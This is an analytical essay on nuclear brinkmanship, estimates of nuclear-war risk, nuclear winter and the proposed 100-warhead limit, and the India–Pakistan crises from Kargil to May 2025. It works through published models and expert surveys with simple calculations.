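The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in a book first published in 1960, described a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of threatening to start a nuclear war, a government can do something that might lead to one by accident, and refuse to stop until its rival gives in. Schelling later described two climbers roped together beside a crevasse, a scene that the History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe him. But she might believe that he will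 step closer to the slippery edge, and give way for fear that he will slip and pull her in. Pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk that neither side fully controls is called brinkmanship.

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy called for an option that would "visibly increase the risk of nuclear war", according to *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026). The quarantine of Cuba also raised that risk. Stopping a ship did little damage, but each day of the quarantine gave tired crews another chance to make a mistake.

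The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into formal models, including the one in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003). He measures a state's resolve by the largest risk of disaster it will accept.

That limit is easy to derive. Let g be what a side gains if it prevails and L what it loses if war comes, both measured against backing down, which counts as zero. Let k be the chance that standing firm leads to war, and suppose the rival gives way if war doesn't come. Standing firm is then worth (1 − k)g − kL on average. This is more than zero when

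k < g/(g + L).

It is the same condition as before, with a prize that is certain if there is no war (p = 1), no ordinary costs (c = 0) and no danger in backing down (r = 0). The catastrophe D becomes g + L, because war destroys the prize as well. For a gain of 10, the limit falls as war gets worse:

| Loss from war (L) | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% |
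| 100,000 | 0.01% |

The acceptable risk never reaches zero, so more destructive weapons leave room for coercion but make each side take smaller steps.

If both sides knew each other's limits, neither would have to run much risk. Suppose one side will accept a 2 per cent risk of war and the other only 1 per cent. The first can threaten a risk of 1.5 per cent, and the second will back down at once. The danger comes from the private information that Fearon described. Each side hides its limit and may overstate it, so both may refuse to back down.

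They may also build up a large risk in small steps. Suppose each day of a standoff carries a 0.5 per cent chance of war. A side willing to accept a risk of at most 1 per cent will stay one more day if it expects the other to give way tomorrow. It can make the same choice every day, because the risk it has already survived no longer counts. Over thirteen days the total risk is 6.3 per cent, which it would not have accepted at the start. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* applies a similar idea to conventional wars between nuclear powers, where the length of the fighting affects the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange.

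Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a model of the Cuban crisis as brinkmanship and found that the outcome came very close to the brink. The result is only as reliable as the model's payoffs, which include how much Khrushchev valued Cuba, something nobody measured.

Kennedy's advisers disagreed partly about whether the chance of removing the missiles mattered more than the chance of nuclear war. According to a history of the crisis by James Blight and David Welch, cited in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the hawks wanted the option most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted the option least likely to end in nuclear war, even if it worked less well. Suppose an air strike has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, while a quarantine has a 60 per cent chance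 of success and a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. If removing the missiles is a gain of 10 and nuclear war is a loss of L, the air strike is worth 9 − 0.05L and the quarantine 6 − 0.01L. The air strike is better if L is below 75, and the quarantine is better if L is above 75. Once L passes 600, even the quarantine is worse than leaving the missiles in place. A later model by Powell includes this trade-off, so that using more military power also means running more risk.

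Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war had been one in three, as Bunn records, and this is hard to fit into the formula. Nobody should knowingly accept a risk that high unless the gain is at least half as large as the loss from a nuclear war, and removing some missiles from Cuba was plainly not worth that much. Kennedy may not have meant the figure so exactly. Theodore Sorensen, the aide who reported it, wrote of the odds that the Soviets would go "all the way to war", which might have meant a conventional war. Kennedy may also have thought that backing down would bring a worse crisis later, over Berlin. That would make r greater than zero, and the same reasoning led Germany's leaders to accept the risk of war in 1914.

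Schelling's theory depends on wars that can begin without anyone quite deciding to start them. An essay published by RJISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, questions that assumption, and Trachtenberg's doubts about the "war by timetable" of 1914 are another reason to question it. If governments can always stop in time, approaching the brink of war should frighten nobody. McDermott and a colleague explain the risk differently. People vary in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience, so they react differently to danger, and no leader can be sure how the other will behave.

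That fits Cuba well. Two generals, not a machine, decided to fire the missile that killed Anderson. They acted on their own because they couldn't find their commander. Kennedy then decided not to hit back.

### What eighty years without nuclear war prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war stays at a every year, the chance of at least one in 80 years is 1 − (1 − a)^80.

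| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of at least one in 80 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.3% | 21% | 79% |
| 1% | 55% | 45% |
| 3% | 91% | 9% |

A yearly risk of nuclear war of 3 per cent looks unlikely, because the world would have needed a lot of luck to avoid one for eighty years. The record is much weaker evidence for choosing between lower figures. Someone who thought in 1945 that yearly risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent were equally likely should now think the lower figure about twice as likely as the higher. The difference matters because, over the next century, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent gives about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 1 per cent gives about 63 per cent.

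The risk was not constant, either. If 1962 carried a one-in-three chance of war and every other year 0.3 per cent, the chance of a war over the whole period was about 47 per cent, and most of that danger fell within the two weeks of the crisis.

Since the record can't settle the question, researchers have asked people to guess. In the largest survey of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045.

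| Group | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% |

Over the 21 years to 2045, the experts' median estimate averages about 0.24 per cent a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05 per cent. Both are below 1 per cent, but the question covers only very large wars, so a single bomb on a military base would not count.

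Earlier surveys covered different events, which partly explains why their estimates differ. In 1997 the median estimate of 11 nuclear experts was a 29 per cent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or 0.68 per cent a year. In 2005 the median estimate of 79 security specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 per cent a year. No attack came, but that is only weak evidence against a 20 per cent forecast. In 2022 a group of 12 experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8 per cent, or 0.11 per cent a year.

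Experts disagree far more about how a particular crisis would unfold. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment ran three workshops at which 36 forecasters and specialists estimated the chance that an invented crisis, beginning with 25 deaths, would escalate step by step to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, the estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for an all-out nuclear war would be about eleven seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

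Some of this range comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance gets one in 100,000 for all five, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets one in ten billion. Answers did not differ systematically by expertise, so asking only the nuclear specialists would not have narrowed the range.

Institutions still rely largely on judgment to estimate the risk of nuclear war. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* warned of a "non-zero" risk that nuclear war and the famine after it could end humanity this century. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission used expert opinion and forecasts made in 2022 because it had no historical record to model.

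### Deterrence or luck

In the survey by Williams and colleagues, forecasters who gave low estimates pointed to the long record without nuclear use, the fear of mutual destruction and better safeguards against accidents. They also assumed that most leaders are rational. Those who gave high estimates pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control.

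The physicist Max Tegmark puts more weight on luck, arguing in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that a nuclear war would most likely begin by accident, and that one might already have happened but for a few individuals such as Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Petrov was a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system indicated that missiles were coming from the United States. He correctly judged it a false alarm. But he had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to act on it.

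Near-accidents are therefore poor evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose there have been ten incidents as serious as these. If each had a one in a hundred chance of ending in nuclear war, the combined risk was about 10 per cent. If each had a one in ten chance, it was about 65 per cent. Survivors would see the same record in both cases, ten incidents and no nuclear war, and more archival work on B-59 will not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

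Deterrence and luck are also less separate than the argument suggests. Kennedy held back after Anderson's death because he feared what would follow, as a believer in deterrence would expect. But fear of retaliation restrains people who understand their situation, and Savitsky, by Ketov's account, thought the war had already started. The threat of retaliation could no longer deter him, and it was lucky that Arkhipov was still on the conning tower.

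The survey's experts seem to share this worry about mistaken attacks. The median expert thought that a launch by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack would triple the risk of catastrophe, while an accidental nuclear explosion by 2030 would leave the risk unchanged. Some forecasters thought an accidental explosion would lower the risk by frightening governments into action.

After the crisis, Washington and Moscow set up the "hotline", a direct line between their leaders. In 2024 the median expert thought that a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, but that governments had only a 15 per cent chance of agreeing to build one.

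## Nuclear winter and the proposed limit of 100 warheads

Kennedy's choices in October 1962 depended on what the Soviet Union might do in return. Suppose instead that a country could destroy every enemy weapon in a first strike, so that nobody could retaliate. The chance of catastrophe q would seem to fall to zero, and under the condition pG − c > (q − r)D the attack might be worthwhile. Since the 1980s many climate scientists have argued that it still wouldn't be, because soot from the burned cities would darken the sky over the attacker too, causing the cooling and crop failure they call nuclear winter. This is a form of blowback, the harm a weapon does to its user without any retaliation. Two researchers have used nuclear winter to estimate how many warheads a country could fire before it hurt itself unacceptably.

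### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere releases about 35 per cent of its energy as heat and another 50 per cent as a blast wave, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress. The heat can start fires many kilometres away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If enough fuel lies close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot high into the atmosphere. Because warheads are smaller than they were in the 1960s, these fires now matter much more for the climate than the mushroom clouds do.

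How long soot stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain and very little vertical mixing, so soot there can last for years and spread around the world. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher.

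Soot from a nuclear war blocks sunlight, so the land cools within weeks, less water evaporates and less rain falls. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) report in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* that 5 million tons of soot, a common estimate for a war between India and Pakistan, would cut the world's production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 per cent in the first year. That is much more than the worst natural variation on record.

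One estimate is that about six billion people would die of famine after a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tons of soot. It assumes that international trade stops, that people waste no food and that they eat half of the livestock in the first year. It also assumes that each country gives as many people as it can enough food to stay active, and gives the rest nothing. This last assumption keeps the estimate low, because sharing the food equally could leave nearly everyone with too little.

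### Self-assured destruction

The astronomer Carl Sagan belonged to the group that introduced the idea of nuclear winter in 1983, and he saw what it meant for strategy. Even if the United States won a nuclear war with little damage from retaliation, he reasoned, the smoke from burning Soviet cities could threaten its survival. Edward Teller, the nuclear physicist who opposed him, did not directly deny that the world might cool. He argued that nobody knew enough to say, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

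In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) gave Sagan's argument its current name, a play on mutual assured destruction. They argued that a war fought with the arsenals allowed by New START could still cause a nuclear winter, so an attack by either side could be suicidal. Even 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on cities in India and Pakistan, with about 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's arsenal, could reduce farm output in parts of the United States and China by about 20 per cent for four years and by 10 per cent for a decade.

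Blowback adds a new term to the condition. Let B(n) be the attacker's expected loss from the soot of its own n warheads. If a first strike removes all chance of retaliation, and the attacker faced no danger by waiting, attacking pays when

pG − c > B(n).

The attacker would suffer this loss even if no one retaliated, so it can't reduce the loss by disarming the enemy. Firing fewer warheads or aiming them away from cities would limit the damage, so blowback should deter a massive attack on cities much better than a small attack on missile silos.

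### How Pearce and Denkenberger reached 100

In *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) tried to estimate something like B(n). They looked for the number of warheads beyond which a country would do unacceptable damage to its own society by using them. They assumed, in the attacker's favour, that every warhead hits its target, nobody retaliates and no fallout drifts back. They chose the United States as the attacker because it is rich and could feed itself without trade. They also assumed that Americans switch to a nearly vegan diet and waste little food, and that people who will eventually starve get no food from the start.

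The model assigns a range of values to each uncertain step, including how much fuel the warheads hit, how much of it burns in a firestorm, how much becomes soot, how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and how far temperatures and harvests then fall. It picks a random value from each range, calculates how many people would starve, and repeats this many times to get an average.

They had built the model for a war in which both the United States and Russia fire, so for an attack by the United States alone with 7,000 warheads, they halved the soot. For smaller attacks, they assumed that soot is proportional to the square root of the number of warheads, because a country with fewer warheads would aim them at the most densely built areas, where each warhead burns the most fuel. A thousand warheads therefore make √(1,000/7,000), or 38 per cent, as much soot as 7,000. They estimated that 100 warheads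 would make about 4 million tons of soot, and the other amounts in the table follow from that figure.

| Warheads fired by the United States | Soot compared with 7,000 warheads | Soot in the stratosphere (million tons) | Expected American starvation deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 100% | 33 | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 38% | 13 | 140,000 |
| 100 | 12% | 4 | 0 |

Reducing the number of warheads from 7,000 to 1,000 cuts soot by 62 per cent but deaths by 97 per cent. The United States grows far more food than its people need to survive, so mass starvation starts only once crop losses exceed that surplus. The death tolls are also averages, and even with 7,000 warheads the possible outcomes range from no Americans starving to many more than 5 million.

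The square-root rule is based on reasoning, not measurement. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, 100 of them would make about half a million tons instead of 4 million, so the rule doesn't favour the attacker for small numbers of warheads. The starting figures do favour the attacker, however. Pearce and Denkenberger cite an estimate of 5 million tons from only fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs on China, and another of 23 million tons from a single American submarine carrying 144 warheads of 100 kilotons each. Under their rule, 23 million tons would take about 3,300 warheads.

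The paper proposing the limit also had to show that 100 warheads would still deter. An earlier study had estimated that fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs on China's largest cities would have killed about 17 million people in 2007. The paper doubles this to 34 million for 100 bombs, about 2.5 per cent of the Chinese population. Doubling is a generous assumption, since the second fifty would fall on smaller cities, but the paper points out that China has urbanised since and that most warheads are now far more powerful. For comparison, it puts First World War deaths at 18 million.

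Whether 2.5 per cent is enough depends on the standard used. It is about a tenth of what McNamara required, but Bundy would have thought it far more than enough.

### What the limit of 100 depends on

At 100 warheads, the model predicts no starvation in the United States. Pearce and Denkenberger still conclude that firing more than 100 would be against the country's interests. Their argument for the United States depends on food prices, hunger short of starvation, and a judgment about what is unacceptable.

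They cite an estimate that a 10 per cent shortfall in world food production would triple the price of grain. The world grows about 2.7 billion tons of grain a year. Valuing this at the 2015 retail price of wheat flour, $1.15 a kilogram, they calculate that the world would pay an extra $6 trillion a year for grain, and at least an extra $12 trillion a year for all food. Americans consume more than a tenth of the world's food, so their share of the extra cost would exceed $12 trillion over a decade.

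This estimate looks much too high. Most of the retail price of flour pays for milling, packaging and selling it, and wheat traded for roughly 20 cents a kilogram in those years. At that price, the extra cost of grain comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, less than a fifth of the estimate. The United States also exports grain, so American farmers would gain much of what American shoppers lost.

Higher prices would still hurt the poor badly. In 2016, 12.3 per cent of American households sometimes struggled to afford enough food, and in 4.9 per cent people ate less because of it. Pearce and Denkenberger expect 100 warheads to force many of the other struggling households to eat less too. But a government could prevent much of this by paying for their food, and a government willing to burn a hundred foreign cities might not be deterred by higher food prices at home.

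Pearce and Denkenberger also left ozone out of their calculation. Soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet light. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimate that 5 million tons of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia over a century. A war producing 150 million tons would lead to about 17,000 fewer such deaths, because the soot would block the ultraviolet light. Both figures assume that nobody dies in the war or the famine and that people spend as much time outdoors as before. Since 100 warheads produce roughly 4 million tons of soot in Pearce and Denkenberger's model, skin cancer might kill more Americans than starvation would, but over many decades.

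Their strongest comparison is for 1,000 warheads. The expected 140,000 American deaths are nearly 50 times the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States spent trillions of dollars on security. This is a good argument against firing 1,000 warheads, but it gives little support for a limit of 100. They ran no case between 100 and 1,000, so the results fit a limit of 200 or 400 equally well.

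How many deaths are unacceptable also depends on what a country is fighting for, which the calculation leaves out. About 405,000 Americans died in the Second World War, and few in the country concluded that it should have stayed out. A government that thought its survival was at stake might accept 140,000 deaths, though probably not 5 million. In the condition, the largest attack that is still worthwhile grows with G, so no single number of warheads can be the threshold for every war.

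The argument is different for six of the nine nuclear-armed states. It assumes that trade collapses, factories stop and farm yields return to their preindustrial level of about 1.5 tons of grain per hectare. Israel, China, Britain and North Korea could then feed far fewer people than they have, and India and Pakistan would also fall short. Pearce and Denkenberger propose that a fall of 10 per cent or more in world food production would trigger this collapse, and they note that many countries banned food exports in 2007 and 2008 after a shortfall of less than 1 per cent. Export bans are likely, but much more would have to go wrong before farms had no fertiliser or tractor fuel. The assumption is pessimistic, although the calculation is supposed to favour the attacker.

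The limit of 100 is also a limit for each country, so nine countries at the limit would have 900 warheads between them. Robock and Toon had proposed 100 for the whole world, and Seth Baum, who has suggested replacing nuclear weapons with a deterrent that would not cause a nuclear winter, proposed 50.

### Aiming at military sites and surviving a first strike

Pearce and Denkenberger answer two objections. One is that a country could aim at military targets, many of which lie far from cities and would produce little soot. They reply that such an attack would deter less than a threat to cities. That is a fair answer about threats, but a country trying to disarm its enemy would aim at silos and bases even if doing so deterred less.

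The National Academies committee set out four plausible scenarios that can be used to check how much soot such an attack might make. In them, most of the warheads fall on military targets outside cities.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or near cities | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large exchange between major powers | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Moderate exchange, such as one between the United States and China | 400 | 180 | 220 |
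| Regional exchange | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| Single warhead, to show resolve | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the largest scenario, about 200 of each side's 1,000 warheads might land in or near cities. By the square-root rule, 200 warheads would produce 5.7 million tons of soot, compared with 13 million if all 1,000 hit cities. Not all 200 would land in the densest districts, though most are more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. An American attack of this kind would probably cause far fewer than 140,000 starvation deaths in the United States, and perhaps none. The objection therefore holds for the kind of attack that has worried strategists most since the 1960s.

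The other objection is that a country needs spare warheads because a first strike might destroy many of them. Pearce and Denkenberger reply that it should put its 100 warheads on submarines or aircraft. Submarines are a good answer, and a much better one than aircraft on known airfields, but they spend time in port. If only a third of the 100 warheads were at sea during the attack, and a missile defence stopped 90 per cent of those, about three would get through. Pearce and Denkenberger grant that first strikes combined with missile defences need more study.

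The proposed limit of 100 warheads equates the number a country owns with the number it would fire. A state that owns 300 so that 100 survive an attack does not plan to cause itself more blowback than 100 warheads would, but in a war it might fire all 300.

### Why the size of the fires is still in dispute

The National Academies committee reviewed the research on each step from a nuclear war to its effects on people, and found that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but they know much less about which targets a war would hit, how modern cities burn, what share of the smoke is soot, how high it rises and how people would respond to shortages. The committee did no modelling of its own, did not link its four scenarios to any outcome and left out radioactive fallout. It thought countries would use about half of their stockpiles,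 whereas some earlier studies had assumed they would use all of them. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios on different models and compare the results.

Daniel (2025), in *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the National Academies study found the nuclear-winter scenario of the 1980s outdated in its precision and assumptions. Robock and colleagues say the study echoes the 1980s understanding that smoke in the stratosphere would cause a nuclear winter. These readings are compatible, because the study's doubts are mostly about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. Committee members said at its launch that only the larger scenarios were likely to have global effects, and that the effects of smaller ones would depend on the circumstances, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll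 out study on enviro effects*. If they are right, a limit as low as 100 warheads is hard to defend on climate grounds alone.

The most direct challenge to the theory of nuclear winter has come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In 2018 a team there led by Jon Reisner simulated a regional nuclear war and found no nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares this work with that of a rival group led by Michael Mills and finds that both used the same climate model but disagreed about the fires. The Los Alamos scientists think firestorms are unlikely in cities built mainly of concrete, and that much less soot would reach the stratosphere. The two groups also disagree about whether moisture condensing in the smoke would help lift it, as it does in very large wildfires.

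Simulations at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, show that cooling depends heavily on how much fuel burns. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre of city, rain soon removed the soot and the world did not cool. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 such fires burning at once, the soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier studies. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by surveying how much fuel real cities contain.

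Ross attributes the split to the scientists' institutions. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, tend to doubt it. That incentive is a good reason to check the laboratories' results, but it doesn't show that their fuel estimates are wrong. Ross also complains that the laboratories have far more resources but do not collaborate with the civilian researchers. He says that neither side has been politically neutral, and that the uncertainties are real.

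### New simulations and a United Nations panel

Work since the National Academies study has mostly dealt with what happens once the soot is high in the atmosphere. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated the effects of 12 to 24 million tons of soot, using a Canadian climate model new to this purpose. They released the soot in January over the United States and Russia, near the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. More than two-thirds of it did not rise far and was gone within a year.

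| Change in average global surface temperature | 12 million tons | 24 million tons |
|---|---|---|
| First January and February | −0.4°C | −0.6°C |
| First June to August | +0.4°C | −0.1°C |
| Years 6 to 15 | −0.2°C | −0.6°C |

The brief summer warming surprised the researchers. It happened because soot in the lower atmosphere heated the air, which sent more heat down to the ground. Rainfall stayed low throughout. Doubling the soot more than tripled the lasting cooling, because a thicker soot layer lifts itself more effectively. If that is right, climate damage falls faster than the amount of soot as arsenals shrink, which would make small attacks less harmful to the attacker and large ones more harmful.

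A British model produced much more cooling from far less soot. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulated war that put 5 million tons of soot into the stratosphere. In the first year, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C, Russia by about 5°C and the United States by about 4°C, and the effects lasted about six years. The two models don't directly contradict each other, because the British figure is for a hemisphere and the other is for the globe, and the British simulation started with its soot higher in the atmosphere.

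The Exeter team assumed the 5 million tons of soot, however, and the amount looks high. The supplement to its study, *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, considers one hundred 15-kiloton weapons and estimates that the border region, home to about 30 million people, contains between 210 and 450 million tons of combustible material. If 2 per cent of what burns becomes soot (an illustrative figure), making 5 million tons would take 250 million tons of fuel, which is more than half of the region's total by the high estimate and more than all of it by the low one. The Hiroshima fire burned about 13 square kilometres, so a hundred such fires would cover about 1,300 of the region's 600,000 square kilometres. Cities hold much more fuel per square kilometre than the countryside does, but probably not enough for those fires to burn 250 million tons.

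Simulations also differ on ozone. In *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) find a global ozone loss of about 12 per cent from 5 million tons of soot, while the two earlier simulations that Xu and colleagues used found losses of about 25 and 40 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues also find that a war between India and Pakistan could destroy about as much ozone as a war between the United States and Russia that produced three times as much soot.

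At Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), speakers stressed that supply chain shocks would spread the damage well beyond the countries at war. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted for a wider review by a new 21-member Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. The UN's last broad study was in 1988, according to its *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel met in Geneva in September 2026 and will report in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, according to Ross, and the United States abstained.

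### Whether planners count the blowback

A loss can restrain a government only if its war planners take that loss into account. After a war exercise in 1958, President Eisenhower's national security adviser, Robert Cutler, told him in a memo that the effect of such a nuclear exchange was "quite incalculable", and that nobody knew what it would do to the weather or to crops. Robock and colleagues, who quote the memo, report that in 2024 the Pentagon's models still covered only prompt effects, mainly blast and some fallout. Robock and Toon wrote in 2012 that planners treated the environmental effects as collateral damage.

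Political leaders may have paid more attention. Robock and colleagues believe that the early research helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to begin cutting their arsenals. Ross thinks that Gorbachev took nuclear winter much more seriously than Reagan's government did. The cuts had other causes too, including the cost of the arms race and the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to say how much the research contributed.

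Some strategists object to studying these effects at all. Robock and colleagues summarise their argument: if the United States dwells on the humanitarian harm, its enemies may conclude that concern for the climate would stop it from using its weapons. The argument has some logic, because the soot from a country's own retaliation would add to its survivors' hunger, which makes its threat to retaliate a little harder to believe.

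At 100 warheads, the risk of nuclear winter would do little to discourage retaliation. If an attacker burned cities with 100 warheads and the victim replied with 100, the soot would rise from about 4 to about 8 million tons by Pearce and Denkenberger's estimates. A country that had just lost tens of millions of people would hardly hold back for that. With thousands of warheads, the climate damage to the retaliator would be severe, but the attacker's own soot would already have damaged the attacker. Plans that leave out this self-inflicted damage therefore greatly understate the harm to the attacker from the largest attacks, but they are probably about right for an attack with a few dozen warheads.

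## India and Pakistan, and limited war between nuclear powers

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Their arsenals have since grown to about 190 Indian and 170 Pakistani warheads, according to SIPRI figures in The Wire. Both exceed the limit of 100 that Pearce and Denkenberger proposed. The two countries have still kept fighting over Kashmir, a mountain region that both claim in full. The Line of Control separates the part India governs from the part Pakistan governs.

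### Kargil, 2019 and May 2025

The three most serious clashes since the tests differed greatly in length, weapons and reach.

| | Kargil, May–July 1999 | February 2019 | 7–10 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Pakistani troops seized posts on India's side of the line | A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama | Gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam |
| Weapons | Infantry, artillery, Indian aircraft | Aircraft on both sides | Aircraft, drones, cruise and ballistic missiles, artillery |
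| Targets | The seized mountain posts | An alleged militant camp, then ground near Indian military sites | Nine alleged militant sites, then radars and air bases |
| Deaths | 527 Indian and 453 Pakistani soldiers, by official counts | Six aboard an Indian helicopter, one civilian on the ground where it crashed, and some villagers under shelling | Fewer than 200 |
| Nuclear signals | A Pakistani threat to use any weapon | Pakistan called a meeting of its nuclear command | Few, until the last morning |
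| How it ended | Pakistan withdrew under American pressure | Pakistan returned a captured pilot | A ceasefire after American diplomacy |

At Kargil, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. From there they could fire on the highway that supplied Indian forces farther north. Pakistan at first said the men were local fighters. India retook most of the posts but lost many soldiers, partly because it ordered its pilots to stay on its own side of the Line of Control.

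Bruce Riedel, who advised President Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for possible use. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief behind the operation, denied this and said the weapons were not yet operational. On 4 July Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw. Sharif agreed, and Musharraf overthrew him three months later.

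In 2019 Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility for the Pulwama bombing. India bombed what it called a training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory, and said it had killed a very large number of militants. Pakistan said the bombs had hit a hillside, and satellite pictures showed the buildings still standing. The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs near Indian military sites, which Pakistan said they had missed on purpose, and shot down an Indian fighter. India said it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, but American officials who had counted Pakistan's F-16s told *Foreign Policy* that none was missing. India also shot down one of its own helicopters by mistake.

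Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, recalled in his memoir that each side told him it believed the other was preparing nuclear weapons. If he is right, the danger was greater than either government admitted in public.

The 2025 fighting went much further. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, is an early attempt to establish what happened. India blamed Pakistan for the killings at Pahalgam, while Pakistan called them a false-flag operation. On 7 May India struck nine sites, two of them in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, which observers had thought too sensitive to hit. India avoided Pakistani military targets to show restraint, but this left Pakistan's air defences intact and may have led to the loss of Indian aircraft. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets. Clary found evidence for up to four losses,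 and NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* names four. India has acknowledged losses without giving a full count.

The two governments also disagreed about who died. Pakistan said the first strikes killed 40 civilians, and India said they killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts the Indian figure, because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had been moving people out of likely targets.

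Over the next two nights, waves of drones flew into northern and western India. Pakistan denied sending any, so when India hit air-defence radars in reply, many Pakistanis saw a new attack. Even those who believed India about the drones might not have thought a strike on Lahore was proportionate to a drone raid on small towns. Each government could think it was only matching the other's attacks, even as the fighting escalated.

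On the last night, India struck several air bases, including Nur Khan, which is just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters that this attack left no option but to retaliate, according to BusinessWorld. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. Arif, a Pakistani analyst, writes in *Escalation and Restraint* that Pakistan struck 26 Indian sites, but Clary found almost no damage to Indian bases. That morning, Pakistani statements mentioned the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it was meeting.

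The two armies' operations chiefs agreed a ceasefire by hotline that evening. Pakistan thanked the United States for mediating, but India insists that the armies settled it between themselves. Clary thinks the Americans played a major part. He notes that something alarmed them on 9 May, before the worst night, though he can only guess what it was.

In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the fighting, said that an Indian drone sent to find radars near Sargodha may have found none and come down by accident on Kirana Hills, a Pakistani nuclear site (The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026)). Four days after the ceasefire, the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* had credited a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites with preventing direct strikes on them. An accidental hit would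 not be a deliberate breach of that agreement, but Pakistani officers watching the drone come down could not have known it was an accident.

### What each side gained

None of the three clashes moved the Line of Control. At Kargil, Pakistan lost hundreds of soldiers and gained no territory, and India lost 527 lives recovering posts it had held the year before.

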